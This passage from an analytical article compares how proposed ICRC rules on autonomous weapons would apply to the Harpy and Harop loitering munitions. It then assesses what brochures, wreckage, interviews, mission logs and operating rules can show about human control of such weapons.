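| Predictable effects | Partly: the matching rule is clear, but the crew may not know which radar it will hit or who will be nearby | Yes, if the operator has a clear view of the target and its surroundings |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Yes: it aims at transmitters, though the radar's crew may die | Yes: a person selects every target |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Yes, if its database contains only military radars | Rule does not apply: an operator may select a bus |
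| Limited area and duration | Only if the crew sets tight limits | Rule does not apply, although the same limits could help |
| No civilians present | Only if the crew chooses the area well, because the seeker cannot check | Rule does not apply, but the operator can look |
| Supervision and timely intervention | No: nobody can intervene after launch | Yes, while the link works and the operator is watching |

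The Harpy does well on targets, but how well it does on area and time depends mostly on the crew. A range of 200 kilometres covers about 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, but a crew could confine the search to one valley. The ICRC gives no maximum in hours or square kilometres, so governments would still have to decide how large a search is acceptable.

Several of the proposed rules do not apply to the Harop because the ICRC wrote them for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A Harop operator could search a crowded city for hours and attack a bus without breaking any of these rules, though the attack could still be a war crime under existing law. The proposals would therefore restrict the Harpy much more than the Harop, although a careless Harop operator might kill more civilians than a carefully planned Harpy mission.

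If some Harops do have an autonomous mode, the ICRC's rules for autonomous weapons would apply whenever crews used it. Bode and Watts would go further in one respect. They want states to preserve direct, real-time human assessment of each target for loitering munitions in general, which would help stop a Harop operator's role from shrinking with each software update.

### What outsiders can verify

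Each kind of evidence can answer only some questions about human control.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure | What a maker offered buyers on a certain date | Which version an army bought, and how crews use it |
| Footage from the munition | That a video link worked for at least part of the flight | Who chose the target, and how carefully |
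| Wreckage | Which sensors and computer it carried, and sometimes its software | Whether the crew had switched a function on |
| Interview | What a maker or soldier is willing to claim | Whether the claim is true or typical |
| Mission log | The mode, search area, commands and timing | What the operator understood |
| Operating rules | What commanders allowed | Whether crews obeyed |

Researchers who keep old brochures and videos can see how a manufacturer's claims change. In a 2018 video, STM advertised that the Kargu-2 could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". After the UN panel's report on Libya, STM's publicity described autonomous navigation and said that an operator fully performed the strike. STM had changed what it was willing to advertise, but the comparison doesn't show whether engineers removed a function. The older wording may also describe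 less autonomy than it seems to, since a person who enters coordinates has already chosen where the munition will strike.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps, but only if the interviewer asks about particular tasks. Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, said in 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". He could have meant that drones chose and attacked targets, or that they flew reconnaissance missions by themselves. An official at the Switchblade's maker has said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". That claim is about what is technically possible and isn't evidence that soldiers have used a Switchblade this way.

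Analysts can draw stronger conclusions by combining several kinds of evidence. If wreckage contains recognition software and no radio receiver, and two captured crew members separately describe launching the munition without choosing a target, the munition probably attacked autonomously. The same software in a munition with a working video link would be much weaker evidence, because an operator might have used the software only to track a vehicle they had chosen.

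Investigators could settle many of these cases with the mission log, but they would still need to know what happened before the recording began. For example, a log might show that an operator approved a strike four seconds after a lorry appeared on the screen. That looks reckless if the crew had not seen the lorry before, but it may have been reasonable if another drone had followed the lorry for an hour and the operator had watched soldiers load it with shells.

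Operating rules would show whether the operator had to wait for a second opinion and whether the crew was allowed to use an autonomous mode if the link failed. Investigators would also need the log, because a crew might have switched the mode on despite a rule against autonomous attacks. A log entry recording the switch would not show whether a commander had given permission.
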